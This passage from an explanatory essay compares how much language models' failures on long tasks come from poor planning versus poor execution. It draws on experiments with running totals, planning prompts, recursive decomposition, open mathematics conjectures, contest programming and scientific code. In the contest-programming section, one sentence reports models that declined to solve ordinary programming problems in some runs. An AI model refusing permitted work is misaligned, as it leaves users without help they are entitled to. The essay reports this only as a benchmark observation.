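In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Sinha, Arun and colleagues ran a cleaner experiment that removed the planning altogether. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of many five-letter words. In each turn the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. The words supply the plan and the dictionary supplies the knowledge, so the model only has to carry out the steps.

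The researchers first tested several sizes of two open models, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma3, and told them to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, was more likely than not to have made an error by turn 15. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns than smaller ones, although the task didn't require extra knowledge or a better plan.

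Accuracy also fell from turn to turn, which the simple formula doesn't allow for. Wrong totals carried over from earlier turns don't explain the drop, because Sinha and colleagues count a turn as correct if the model adds the new number properly to its previous total, even when that total is wrong.

Sinha and colleagues considered whether accuracy fell because the conversation grew longer or because it contained mistakes. To separate the two effects, they rewrote the history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With a fully correct history, the smaller models still did worse than at the start, so length matters. But the models also did worse as the share of errors rose, an effect the researchers call *self-conditioning*. Their explanation is that models learn to continue a text in the likeliest way, and after a page of wrong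 sums, another wrong sum is likely.

Increasing model size fixed only the first problem. Three very large models, including DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but still got worse when it contained errors. So a large model that starts well can do badly after a few mistakes, and a test made up of short problems won't reveal this.

With reasoning switched on, by contrast, the Qwen3 models' accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have taught them to aim for the right answer instead of matching what came before. However, these models also drop their earlier reasoning from the conversation and work through each turn afresh, which could explain the result just as well. Removing old turns helped a Gemma model that didn't reason at length, which supports the second explanation. Removing them works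 for a running total, which depends only on the latest value, but it would be risky in a task where something from turn 3 matters at turn 90.

When told to recheck their work, some of the Gemma models improved at first but then used up their available text sooner. The Qwen3 reasoning models barely improved, and sometimes made arithmetic errors while rechecking.

The researchers also measured how many numbers a model could add in a single turn while getting the total right at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, even the largest open models could add at most about six. Leading reasoning models did far better. The last column below applies the simple formula to their results to show how small the differences per step might be.

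| Model | Steps sustained in one turn | Implied accuracy per step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 99.99% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 99.95% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 99.94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 99.81% |

By this calculation, a model that can sustain 2,176 steps is less than 0.2 percentage points more accurate per step than one that can sustain 120. An ordinary test of single steps would barely show this difference, which is a good reason to take execution seriously. These models date from 2025 and have since been replaced, so the step counts are little guide to what the best models can sustain now. But they do show that execution was improving fast, even without better planning.

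Adding a list of numbers is also an unusually easy case, because the order doesn't matter and a network could in principle learn to do much of it in parallel. Sinha and colleagues tested whether this mattered by having models multiply a chain of small matrices, where the order does matter. The pattern was similar. Without written reasoning, the models couldn't multiply even two matrices, but with it they managed much longer chains.

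Later work has extended the experiment mostly by looking at what else goes wrong in a long run. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) also used Qwen3 models and tested whether they could recognise codes they had already seen. Late in a run, the models increasingly reported new codes as old ones, which may mean that the accumulated codes interfere with one another. *LEAD* (2026) put the solution strategy for its puzzles in the prompt, as the Apple researchers had done, and concluded that even carrying out a given strategy reliably over a long run requires splitting the task up. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) split its Tower of Hanoi run into single moves and took a vote on each one.

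So a decomposition can help a model that already knows how to solve the problem, as it did with the DROP question about Mormons and Muslims. It helps here because errors build up less in shorter pieces.

The two skills are harder to separate in less artificial tasks. Sinha and colleagues searched failures that other researchers had annotated on three agent benchmarks for cases in which earlier mistakes led to more mistakes. They estimate that this happened in about 20% of the failures on GAIA (general research questions), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks described in text). These are rough judgements by people who were looking for the effect. The percentages also include cases in which the agent made a long or illogical plan because of its earlier errors. Someone reading only the final plan would call that a planning failure, although it began as an execution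 error.

### Tasks whose solution everyone knows

The running total tests execution cleanly because it requires no planning, so it can't show how hard planning is. The model never writes its own decomposition, so there is no decomposition gap to measure, and every failure counts as an execution failure by design. The Tower of Hanoi is only slightly better in this respect. Its algorithm is in many textbooks, and a model that recalls it hasn't shown that it could find an algorithm for an unsolved puzzle. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026), a theoretical study of how reliably models can follow plans, makes the same distinction. Its guarantees cover plans that someone supplies and don't establish that a model can discover a valid one.

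Even the Apple experiments hint that finding the steps can be the obstacle. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi, but only about 4 in River Crossing before going wrong, though the puzzle with three pairs can be solved in 11. Small errors have very little chance to accumulate over 11 moves. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the model had seen few worked solutions because larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web. If so, it did badly when it had to find a procedure rather than recall one. They didn't try River Crossing with the algorithm supplied, which would have been the most useful comparison.

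## The view that models can now find their own decompositions

Least-to-most prompting relied on people to work out in advance how to split each type of problem. The case for the third view is that later methods need less and less of this help, and that one of the newest models has solved a few open problems in mathematics without any.

### Plan-and-solve prompting

The first step was to replace worked examples with an instruction. Adding "Let's think step by step" to a problem is often enough to make a model reason in writing. This is called zero-shot chain of thought, because the prompt contains no examples. In *Plan-and-Solve Prompting*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2023) examined the reasoning that a version of GPT-3 produced with this method on 100 GSM8K problems. The model got 46 wrong. It misunderstood the problem in 27 cases, left out a step in 12 and miscalculated in 7.

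Plan-and-solve prompting was meant to deal with the missing steps. A model should be less likely to skip a step if it lists the steps first, so the new instruction is to understand the problem, "devise a plan" and then carry out the plan step by step. The same sentence can be used for any kind of problem. A longer version adds instructions to pick out the relevant quantities, work out intermediate results and take care with the arithmetic.

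| Prompt | Worked examples | Average on six arithmetic datasets | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot chain of thought | None | 70.4% | 56.4% |
| Plan-and-solve | None | 72.9% | 58.2% |
| Plan-and-solve, longer version | None | 76.7% | 59.3% |
| Chain of thought with examples | 4 or 8 | 77.6% | 58.4% |

The longer instruction did almost as well as hand-written examples, but the request for a plan accounts for only 2.5 points of its 6.3-point gain. The rest came with the extra advice. That advice wasn't enough without the plan. When the model was told only to extract the quantities and then solve the problem, its GSM8K score fell to 50.5%. Wording mattered too. Three versions of the longer prompt scored 42.9%, 43.7% and 46.0% on one of the six datasets, and the average above uses the best of them.

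Planning also did little to reduce the most common error, misunderstanding the problem. The longer prompt reduced missing steps from 12 to 7 and miscalculations from 7 to 5, but the model still misunderstood 27 problems. A model that misreads a problem will plan for the wrong one. *Knowing What to Solve Before How* (2026) therefore adds a stage before the plan, in which the model works out what the problem is asking.

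Wang and colleagues found a plan in 90 of 100 sampled outputs and took this as a sign of strong planning ability. This shows that the model will write a plan when asked, but not that the plans are good. Letting the model answer ten times and taking the most common answer helped far more, raising accuracy on GSM8K to 70.7% with zero-shot chain of thought and 73.7% with the longer planning prompt. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the methods that followed, concludes that a plan narrows down a system's next steps but doesn't guarantee that they are correct.

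### Recursive decomposition with dependencies

Plan-and-solve leaves the plan and the solution in one stream of text. *Recursive Decomposition with Dependencies for Generic Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning* (Hernández-Gutiérrez, Nikitin and colleagues, 2025) separates them, as least-to-most prompting does, but its examples can come from other kinds of problem. People supply more text than in plan-and-solve, but they still don't tell the model how to split the problem at hand.

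One of their test tasks is to replace each word in a list with its number of letters and then reverse the list. The method has four stages:

1. **Split.** The prompt tells the model that it manages a few workers and asks it to write a subproblem for each. The workers won't see the original problem, so every subproblem has to contain all the information needed to solve it. If the problem is easy enough for one worker, the model says so instead.
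2. **Record dependencies.** Each subproblem has a label. If P-1 is to count the letters, P-2 can be to reverse the list that P-1 produces. An ordinary program reads the labels and works out which subproblems have to come first.
3. **Solve.** The model keeps splitting the subproblems until it judges them easy enough, then solves those with a standard method such as chain of thought.
4. **Merge.** The model combines the answers into an answer to the problem one level up, and so on up to the original. The prompt allows it to correct any mistakes it notices on the way.

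The researchers tested this on Llama 3 70B, an open model that Meta released in 2024. They compared the recursive method with chain of thought, which was allowed several attempts so that both methods used a similar amount of computation. Chain of thought did better on short lists but worse on long ones. The recursive method overtook it somewhere between 10 and 20 words when the task was to join a letter from each word, and between 5 and 7 on the reversal task. The recursive method also took less time.

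A simple formula explains why there is a crossover. Let *d* be the chance that the model splits the problem correctly, *m* the chance that it merges the answers correctly, and *s*₁ to *s*ₖ the chances that it solves each of the *k* subproblems. Then

accuracy = d × m × s₁ × s₂ × … × sₖ

None of these factors can be greater than 1, so splitting can beat a direct attempt only if *d* × *m* is higher than the direct success rate and every subproblem is easier than the whole problem. Hernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues prove that both conditions are necessary, but together they aren't sufficient. Suppose *d* is 98%, *m* is 97%, and the model solves each of four subproblems 95% of the time. Splitting then succeeds about 77% of the time. If the model can solve the whole problem directly 85% of the time, both conditions hold, but splitting lowers accuracy. With these values, splitting helps only when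 the problem is hard enough that the direct success rate is below about 77%.

In a common failure, the model answered a small subproblem wrongly and carried the error upwards as it merged the results. It also sometimes got the labels wrong, so that a subproblem asked it to reverse a list but didn't include one. The merging stage could correct such cases, because the model saw the larger problem again and solved it directly. The final answer was then correct even though the decomposition had failed, so a score based on final answers would count the failed decomposition as a success.

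Both test tasks involve lists, and cutting a list into shorter lists is an easy split to think of. So the experiment shows that a model can apply a familiar kind of split without seeing examples of the task, and that shorter pieces reduce errors in carrying it out. It is much weaker evidence about problems where the useful split is hard to see. The researchers point out that some problems, especially in the natural sciences, don't divide easily. They also didn't test the model with plans that people had written for each problem, so the decomposition gap can't be calculated.

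### Planning only after a direct attempt fails

If planning hurts on easy problems and helps on hard ones, a system needs a way to tell them apart. *PaT* (short for "Planning-after-Trial"; Yoon, Lee and colleagues, 2026) has the model try the problem first and plan only if that attempt fails. The method is for programming, where running the code gives a fairly clear sign of failure.

The model writes several candidate programs and about seven tests for each problem. If any candidate passes all the tests, the system returns it without planning. Otherwise, a planner writes a new main program that relies on smaller helper functions and describes each one. The system treats each helper as a new problem, trying to write it directly and planning only if that fails. It then assembles the pieces and runs the tests on the whole program. If some tests still fail, the planner tries again, keeping the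 helpers that work, until a new plan passes no more tests than the last one.

The main comparison is with FunCoder, an earlier method that plans for every problem. On two standard sets of short Python tasks, the small model Qwen3-4B solved 76.1% directly, 81.2% with FunCoder and 83.1% with Planning-after-Trial, which cost a little over half as much as FunCoder. Qwen3-32B, which is eight times as large, solved 83.4% directly.

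The harder xCodeEval collection shows where the gains stop. Costs in the table are multiples of a single direct attempt by the same model.

| Model and method | Easy | Mid | Hard | Expert | All | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, one direct attempt | 37.7% | 17.9% | 3.4% | 0% | 18.4% | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, best of five | 51.9% | 29.5% | 8.0% | 0% | 27.0% | 4.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, FunCoder | 55.2% | 29.5% | 12.6% | 0% | 29.0% | 13.0 |
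| Qwen3-4B, Planning-after-Trial | 61.7% | 40.2% | 14.9% | 0% | 34.2% | 17.9 |
| Qwen3-32B, one direct attempt | 54.6% | 39.3% | 11.5% | 0% | 30.8% | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-32B, best of five | 71.0% | 50.0% | 14.9% | 0% | 39.8% | 3.3 |
| Qwen3-32B, FunCoder | 74.9% | 54.5% | 16.1% | 0% | 42.4% | 7.9 |
| Qwen3-32B, Planning-after-Trial | 74.3% | 54.5% | 18.4% | 1.7% | 43.0% | 6.0 |

For the larger model, simply trying five times accounts for 9.0 of the 12.2 points gained. Planning-after-Trial also cost nearly twice as much as five attempts, so spending the same money on more attempts might have gained some of the remaining 3.2 points. On the expert problems, self-generated plans achieved almost nothing, since the 1.7% is two problems out of about 118. Without a correct plan to compare against, we can't tell whether the models planned badly there or couldn't write the code.

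The costs also suggest when it makes sense to try first. Suppose a direct attempt costs *T* and succeeds with probability *q*, while planning and then solving costs *D*. Planning every time costs *D*, and trying first costs

T + (1 − q) × D

on average. Leaving accuracy aside, trying first is cheaper whenever *q* is greater than *T*/*D*. If planning costs five times as much as an attempt, the threshold is 20%. Qwen3-4B is far above that on the short Python tasks and slightly below it on xCodeEval, where Planning-after-Trial did in fact cost more than FunCoder. (The factor of five is invented, and the method also makes more plans on hard problems, so this gives only the direction.)

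The models were not very good at judging when to plan. FunCoder's prompt allows the model to split a function if it is too hard. In Planning-after-Trial, the model is told that a direct attempt has failed and that it must split the function. Qwen3-4B split hard problems much more often under the second prompt, and Yoon and colleagues conclude that models left to decide when to split may underestimate the difficulty. Failed tests are a better guide, but the model also writes the tests. On one of the two Python sets, Qwen3-4B's tests were free of errors for only 63.4% of problems. For the remaining problems, a correct program could fail a faulty test and trigger unnecessary planning.

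Yoon and colleagues also gave the planning to a stronger model. On the short Python tasks, Qwen3-4B scored 83.1% when it wrote code from its own plans and 84.8% when it used plans by Qwen3-32B. Qwen3-32B scored 88.4% when it did both jobs. Better planning therefore added 1.7 points, and better coding added another 3.6. The 1.7 points don't come from better splits alone, because the planner also writes the main program. This is some of the better evidence for the third view, at least on easy tasks, because the small model's plans were nearly as useful as those of a model eight times its size.

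### Whether reasoning models need a separate plan

All of these systems prompt the model for a plan at some point. A reasoning model can instead choose its intermediate steps as it works, and drop any that don't help. Its training rewards correct final answers, which should indirectly favour useful ways of splitting a problem. If so, a separate planning stage may add little, and could even do harm by making the model commit to a plan before it has learned anything from working on the problem.

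*OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) tests this view. Its benchmark has 492 unproved conjectures about sequences of whole numbers, each of which a model must prove or disprove. They are written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. Google DeepMind had already tried them with AlphaProof Nexus, a system with a lot of built-in structure. It keeps a collection of proof sketches, which are partial proofs with gaps for the subgoals. Some agents rewrite the sketches, others rank them, and a specialised prover can work on the gaps. The system resolved 44 of the conjectures, or 9%.

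Adamczewski gave general-purpose models a simple loop in which they could run commands, edit files and check their remaining budget. Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 147 conjectures, or 30%, at a similar cost per solution. The models were a few months newer than the one in AlphaProof Nexus, so the simpler design doesn't fully explain the result. A second comparison, on a random sample of 100 conjectures, avoids this problem. Adamczewski let the models delegate work to copies of themselves, store notes and keep a to-do list, and none of this affected accuracy.

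We would expect this result if the models already split problems well without such tools, but also if they split problems badly and a to-do list only gave them somewhere to write down the bad splits. Adding planning tools can't show which explanation is right, because the model still has to come up with the plan.

### Open mathematics problems posed whole

An open problem is a stricter test of whether a model can find its own route, because nobody has a full solution to give it. The OEIS conjectures are open, but most have probably received little attention from mathematicians, so some may be easy. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, therefore uses 68 conjectures from the many problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website cataloguing Erdős's problems, picked the conjectures that seemed most difficult and interesting. A human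 solution to any of the 68 would merit a paper in a high-level journal.

Each model received the bare statement in Lean and had one attempt, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. It had no internet access, but it could search 476,000 mathematics papers from before 2023. It could also delegate work and keep a to-do list. People had chosen the problems and built these tools, but nobody told the model how to split them up or guided it as it worked.

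A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68, and the other four models solved none. It also disproved a third conjecture, which Erdős had first worked on in 1931, but that took $405 and so didn't count. With further attempts and larger budgets, it solved 5 in total:

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 |
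| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 |

For these five, the model received no outside decomposition of the whole problem. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who finds that working out the statements of the crucial lemmas is often much harder than proving them. A model that starts with only the final statement has to do both. On a first look, the six solutions to problem 74 seem to contain three different arguments, and so do the four proofs of problem 126. The model was therefore not just repeating one route it happened to know.

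Some pieces may still have come from the literature. For example, mathematicians had already proved many special cases of problem 571, and they will need time to work out how the new proof relates to that work.

The results also don't show that Astra made an explicit plan. Problem 74 concerns infinite graphs (networks of points and lines) in which any finite part can be made two-colourable by removing very few lines. Two-colourable means that the points can be coloured with two colours so that no line joins points of the same colour. Erdős and two colleagues suspected that such a graph might still need infinitely many colours. Astra's proof removes a few lines at a time until two colours are enough, then puts the lines back in stages and shows that three colours are always enough. The chain of intermediate graphs is a decomposition in the full sense, because each stage needs only the colouring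 from the one before. But the finished proof would look the same whether Astra wrote down that chain at the start or put it together piece by piece after many false starts, so the transcripts would be a better place to look for evidence of a plan.

The success was also unreliable. Two of the five problems each took three attempts for one solution. Another 56 conjectures remained unsolved after two to five attempts each, 172 in total.

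Newer results had raised the number solved to 17 of the 68 by 29 October 2026, according to the benchmark's web page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of those solutions came from OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs. Epoch AI, the research organisation behind the benchmark, keeps outside solutions separate from its own runs. This distinction matters here because companies' announcements often don't reveal how many attempts failed or how much people helped.

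People also still choose most of the problems. The Decoder's *OpenAI announces its "next major model" Astra* reports that OpenAI had already announced in August that an internal version of Astra had solved ten open problems. thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* includes a report that two existing models could prove one of the results in an ordinary chat. That problem may have stayed open because nobody had asked a model to prove it.

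### Whether supplied plans would unlock the rest

The main objection to the third view is that solving some hard problems doesn't show why a model fails on the others. Astra could be failing on 63 conjectures because it can't find the right lemmas for them. If a person supplied those lemmas, Astra might solve many of these conjectures. The decomposition gap would then be large on the problems that matter most.

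The failures have other possible causes, though. Every unsuccessful attempt in the benchmark run hit the spending limit, and writing a proof in Lean can take far more work than finding it. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an earlier AI solution to another Erdős problem that took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language and 1.2 million lines in Lean. Most of those lines derive a known result that the 18-page version could cite. A model could have the right plan for a problem like that and still hit the spending limit before finishing the proof. On the OEIS conjectures, the share solved rose by roughly ten percentage points for every tenfold increase in spending, so some failures probably came from too small a budget.

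For most of the unsolved conjectures, nobody can supply a plan that is known to work. But others have now solved 12 that Astra failed to solve in Epoch's attempts. Researchers could give Astra the main lemmas from those proofs, without the proofs of the lemmas, and see how many of the 12 it can solve. If it solved most of them, that would show that the obstacle was finding the lemmas.

Even then, it would be hard to write a plan that didn't give too much away. Problem 548 is the claim that a graph with enough lines must contain every tree (a connected network without loops) of a given size. Astra's proof is short, and its main idea is to count certain orderings of the graph's points in two ways. A lemma specifying what to count would contain a large part of the solution.

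## How much a correct plan adds in programming and proof

A computer can test a program by running it and check a formal proof line by line. This settles most arguments about whether an answer is right, so experiments in these two fields come closest to a direct test of the view that finding the decomposition is the hard part.

*Idea First, Code Later* (Hadhoud, Elsetohy and colleagues, 2026) compared plans on contest programming problems. Each problem requires a program that gives the right output on hidden tests within a time limit. The person who set or tested the problem writes an *editorial*, which explains in ordinary language how to solve it and why the method works.

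In one problem, students sit in a long row of seats grouped into pairs, with some seats empty. Every computing student has to end up paired with an arts student. The only move is to shift a student into an empty seat next to them, so the order of the students never changes. The expert's editorial works out how many pairs of seats the first *i* students need:

pairs(i) = 1 + the smaller of pairs(i − 1) and pairs(i − 2)

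The first option is available only if student *i* is an arts student, who may sit alone, and the second only if the last two students make a valid pair. The rearrangement is possible if the final number is no larger than the number of pairs in the row. This decomposition also specifies most of the program, so the experiment measures how much a very detailed plan helps.

### Contest problems with an expert's explanation

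Hadhoud and colleagues tested 19 models on 83 problems from regional rounds of the International Collegiate Programming Contest and from exams in a programming course at the National University of Singapore. Each model had one attempt per problem, in C++. It got the problem alone, with an editorial it had written itself, or with an expert's editorial. The expert editorials count as oracle decompositions because their writers already knew a solution. The two gaps below are calculated from the scores.

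| Model | Direct attempt | Own editorial | Expert's editorial | Decomposition gap | Execution gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 67.5% | 68.7% | 83.1% | 14.4 | 16.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.4% | 45.8% | 72.3% | 26.5 | 27.7 |
| o3 | 51.8% | 45.8% | 63.9% | 18.1 | 36.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 41.0% | 31.3% | 59.0% | 27.7 | 41.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9% | 19.3% | 48.2% | 28.9 | 51.8 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 21.7% | 30.1% | 47.0% | 16.9 | 53.0 |
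| DeepSeek-R1 | 28.9% | 45.8% | 43.4% | −2.4 | 56.6 |
| GPT-4o | 7.2% | 3.6% | 13.3% | 9.7 | 86.7 |
| Average of all 19 | 23.2% | 23.1% | 37.7% | 14.6 | 62.3 |

On average, the models scored no higher when they wrote an editorial first, but scored about 15 points higher when given an expert's editorial, which supports the first view. But the average model still failed on 62% of the problems after an expert had explained how to solve them, which supports the second view at least as strongly.

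Some models did worse with their own editorials than with none. The prompt told them to follow the editorial exactly, so a model had to keep to a bad idea it might otherwise have dropped halfway through. This inflates some of the decomposition gaps. GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, scored nearly 10 points lower when it wrote an editorial first. With the expert's editorial, it scored 27.7 points higher than with its own, but only 18 points higher than in its direct attempt.

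Unlike the other models, DeepSeek-R1 did better with its own editorials than with the experts', solving two more problems. On the easiest third of the problems, it solved 23 of 26 with its own and 17 with theirs. The experts write for people who already know the standard contest techniques, whereas the models' editorials are longer and spell out more steps. For one problem, the annotator found DeepSeek-R1's explanation easier to follow than the official one, although the idea was the same. Some of DeepSeek-R1's execution gap may therefore come from plans that don't suit it.

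### Stronger models and harder problems

The decomposition gap is largest for models of intermediate ability. It is smaller for the stronger GPT-5, and only 2.4 points for Llama-3.3-70B, a fairly weak model that solves 8.4% of the problems even with the expert's editorial.

Part of this is arithmetic. GPT-5 failed on only 31.3% of the problems with its own editorials, so its gap could not have been larger than that. A fairer measure is the share of those failures that the expert's editorial removes:

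share removed = (expert's score − own score) / (100 − own score)

This comes to about 3% for Llama-3.3-70B, 10% for GPT-4o, 36% for Claude Sonnet 4, 49% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 46% for GPT-5. Stronger models generally make better use of a correct plan, though the rise isn't smooth (o3 is at 33%). We would expect this if better coding removes the failures that a plan can't fix, so that the remaining failures are ones a plan can fix.

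Hadhoud and colleagues sorted each contest's problems into thirds by how many human teams had solved them. For the average model, the decomposition gap is about 17 points on the easiest and middle thirds and 10 on the hardest. The execution gap rises from 40 points to 61 to 84. Weak models can't turn editorials for the hardest problems into working programs, so a better plan helps them little. GPT-5's results are more informative because it is much better at this step.

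| GPT-5's results | Easiest 26 problems | Middle 28 | Hardest 29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved with its own editorial | 23 | 21 | 13 |
| Further problems solved with the expert's (net) | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Still unsolved | 1 | 2 | 11 |

Planning mattered more on the middle third of problems by difficulty than on the easiest third. On the hardest third, GPT-5 solved five more problems with the expert's editorials but still failed on eleven. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the decomposition gap grew from 19 points on the easiest third to 29 on the middle and 31 on the hardest, while the execution gap grew faster, from 8 to 21 to 52. These figures are imprecise because there are only a few problems in each group, but they don't fit the idea that the main difficulty in hard problems is finding the plan.

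All 19 models have newer successors. Neither gap could be measured on this set for a model that solves nearly every problem directly, so the experiment would need harder problems to test current models.

### What still fails with a correct explanation

Across the whole experiment, the most common failure was a program that ran but gave a wrong answer. Expert editorials reduced these failures without eliminating them. Running out of time was more common among some of the stronger models, especially Anthropic's. Two models, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, often produced code that didn't compile, even with an expert's editorial. In 91 of the 4,731 runs, mostly by these two, the model submitted no C++ because it declined to solve the problem, stopped just before writing the program, or wrote Python. The execution gap includes such cases, though they are weak evidence of whether a model can follow a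 plan.

To find out where failures begin, an experienced contest programmer read 22 editorials that GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 had written for one of the contests. Fifteen were correct, and 12 of those led to accepted programs, while none of the seven incorrect ones did. So seven of the ten failures started with a bad plan and three with bad code.

Neither model solved the seating problem. DeepSeek-R1's editorial let students move to any seat, which solves a different problem. GPT-5 paired neighbours from left to right and missed arrangements where an early pairing causes trouble later. In one of the three coding failures, DeepSeek-R1 had the right plan but converted numbers to text at every check, and the program ran out of time.

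This sample is small, and its two models are among the better planners, so it can't outweigh the averages. It does show why the averages need careful interpretation. The overall execution gap is large partly because the averages include many weak models that can barely write contest programs.

Hadhoud and colleagues also separated the planner from the executor. They had three open models write programs from editorials by stronger models. Each model always did at least as well with these editorials as with its own. Many of the pairings did much better, and some did better than the same model did with the expert's editorial. The stronger models had not seen the solutions, so they couldn't have copied them into the editorials. This is good evidence that poor plans were holding the three open models back.

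Another test points the other way. Four open models could revise their work up to five times, and revising the program after receiving only a verdict, such as "wrong answer", helped more than revising the editorial. But the program revisions were better informed, because the verdicts came from the real tests, while a model revising its editorial had only its own assessment of it.

### Plans derived from correct programs

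An earlier paper, *Self-planning Code Generation with Large Language Models* (Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2023), tested the idea of supplying a correct plan for code. It used code-davinci-002 on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems. The model first wrote a numbered plan, guided by eight human-written examples, and then wrote the program from that plan.

A model also wrote the "ground-truth" plans used for comparison, but it could see the correct program. The researchers checked these plans by hand and found poorly described steps in only about 3% of them. The table shows how many problems the model solved, counting a problem as solved if at least one of several sampled programs passed the tests.

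| Condition | 1 sample | 2 samples | 5 samples | 10 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct attempt | 48.1% | 55.1% | 64.7% | 75.0% |
| Own plan | 60.3% | 66.0% | 70.5% | 76.3% |
| Plan derived from the correct program | 74.4% | 75.6% | 85.3% | 89.1% |
| Decomposition gap | 14.1 | 9.6 | 14.8 | 12.8 |
| Execution gap | 25.6 | 24.4 | 14.7 | 10.9 |

The model wrote one plan per problem and kept it, so extra samples varied only the code. They cut the execution gap by more than half but hardly changed the decomposition gap, which makes sense because rewriting the code can't correct a wrong plan. The fixed plan also explains why direct attempts almost caught up by the tenth sample, since each direct attempt could take a new approach.

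The 14.1-point gap is almost the same as GPT-5's on contest problems, but HumanEval problems are far easier. A typical one asks for the *n*-th Fibonacci number that is also prime. Most likely, planning ability has improved a great deal and the gap now appears on harder problems, although the two experiments differ in too many ways to prove it.

Some of the gap on HumanEval probably comes from leakage. The ground-truth plans describe one particular program, and code written from them resembled that program much more closely than code written from the model's own plans did. The gap is also much smaller in other programming languages, at 5.2 points for Java, 4.5 for JavaScript and 5.3 for Go. If the gain came purely from breaking the problem down better, more of it should appear in those languages too. The model's direct attempts did slightly better in Java and JavaScript than in Python, so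 weaker coding doesn't explain the smaller gaps there. The researchers suspect that planning helped most in Python because they had Python features, such as lists and dictionaries, in mind when they wrote the example plans.

A second collection, MBPP, shows another form of leakage. The model scored 55.7% on it with its own plans and 65.1% with the ground-truth plans. Jiang and colleagues note that some MBPP problems are described too vaguely for even a person to solve. A plan based on the correct program can supply the missing requirements, which better planning could not.

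Swapping the planner avoids this difficulty. Code-cushman-001, a smaller OpenAI model, solved 34.0% of HumanEval problems without a plan and 30.1% with its own plans, but 44.9% with plans by code-davinci-002, which hadn't seen the answers. The newer text-davinci-003 scored 65.4% with either its own plans or code-davinci-002's, so it beat code-davinci-002 only because it wrote better code.

### How short a useful hint can be

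A long plan that gives too much away can be shortened. Wang, Cassano and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation*, using recent contest problems from LiveCodeBench. GPT-4o attempted each problem 1,000 times, and the researchers kept the problems it solved at least once. A model then described a correct program in ordinary language, at various lengths, and the smaller GPT-4o-mini tried the problem with that description.

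Longer descriptions helped more, but even ten tokens (a handful of words) improved accuracy considerably. That is enough to name a method but not to spell out a program, so on these problems GPT-4o-mini could often write the code but was missing the idea. A hint that short hardly breaks the problem down, though. It may work by identifying a familiar method, which the model then uses to break the problem down itself.

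In a second experiment, GPT-4o-mini wrote five solution sketches per problem and then 25 programs from each sketch. Suppose it solves a problem 40% of the time. If most failures come from coding mistakes, programs from each of the five sketches should succeed about 40% of the time. If most failures come from bad ideas, programs from two sketches should nearly always work and programs from the other three almost never. The results were much closer to the second pattern, with the success rates of individual sketches clustered towards 0% and 100%.

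The researchers conclude that most of the variation depends on whether the sketch is correct. But they didn't check whether the sketches were correct. A correct sketch that GPT-4o-mini can't implement would fail 25 times out of 25, so it would look the same as a wrong one. They also left out every problem that the model always or never solved, so the finding covers only the remaining 75.

PlanSearch, a method built on these results, has a model list observations about a problem, combine them in different ways and turn each combination into a plan. With 200 tries at each LiveCodeBench problem, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 55.6% of the problems by plain repetition and 77.0% with PlanSearch. It could produce many of the plans it needed but rarely did so unprompted. For o1-mini, an early reasoning model, the figures were 90.8% and 91.3%, so it seems to have explored enough different plans without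 PlanSearch.

### Scientific programs split by scientists

Contest problems are small and self-contained, whereas *SciCode* (Tian, Gao and colleagues, 2024) uses programs from real research in fields such as optics and quantum chemistry. Scientists split 80 main problems into 338 subproblems, each asking for one function. For each function, they specified the inputs and outputs and, where necessary, wrote scientific background. A main problem counts as solved only if all its functions pass.

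The models scored far better on subproblems than on main problems. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model at the time, solved 26.0% of the subproblems and 4.6% of the main problems. With the background passages, it solved 35.4% and 12.3%. Both scores rely on the scientists' split, so the main-problem score is stricter about errors but doesn't measure how well a model solves a whole problem directly.

Later models also scored poorly, partly because the test rejected correct programs. In *SciCode-Verified*, Hu, Deng and colleagues (2026) found 192 defects that caused this, across 58 of the 64 main problems. One check required agreement to 15 decimal places, which is beyond the precision of ordinary computer arithmetic. The researchers corrected the defects and retested twelve models with the background passages. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on whole problems rose from 23.4% to 92.2%.

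Before the correction, GPT-5.6 Sol's execution gap was 76.6 points. Afterwards it was 7.8. Nearly 69 points of apparent failure to carry out the steps came from the test. (The same researchers found the defects and reviewed the corrections, so an outside check would be welcome.)

The remaining gap between accuracy on subproblems and accuracy on main problems is about what small errors on the subproblems would produce. GPT-5.6 Sol gets 98.3% of subproblems right, and the main problems have about 4.5 subproblems on average, so it would solve about 93% of the main problems if its errors were independent.

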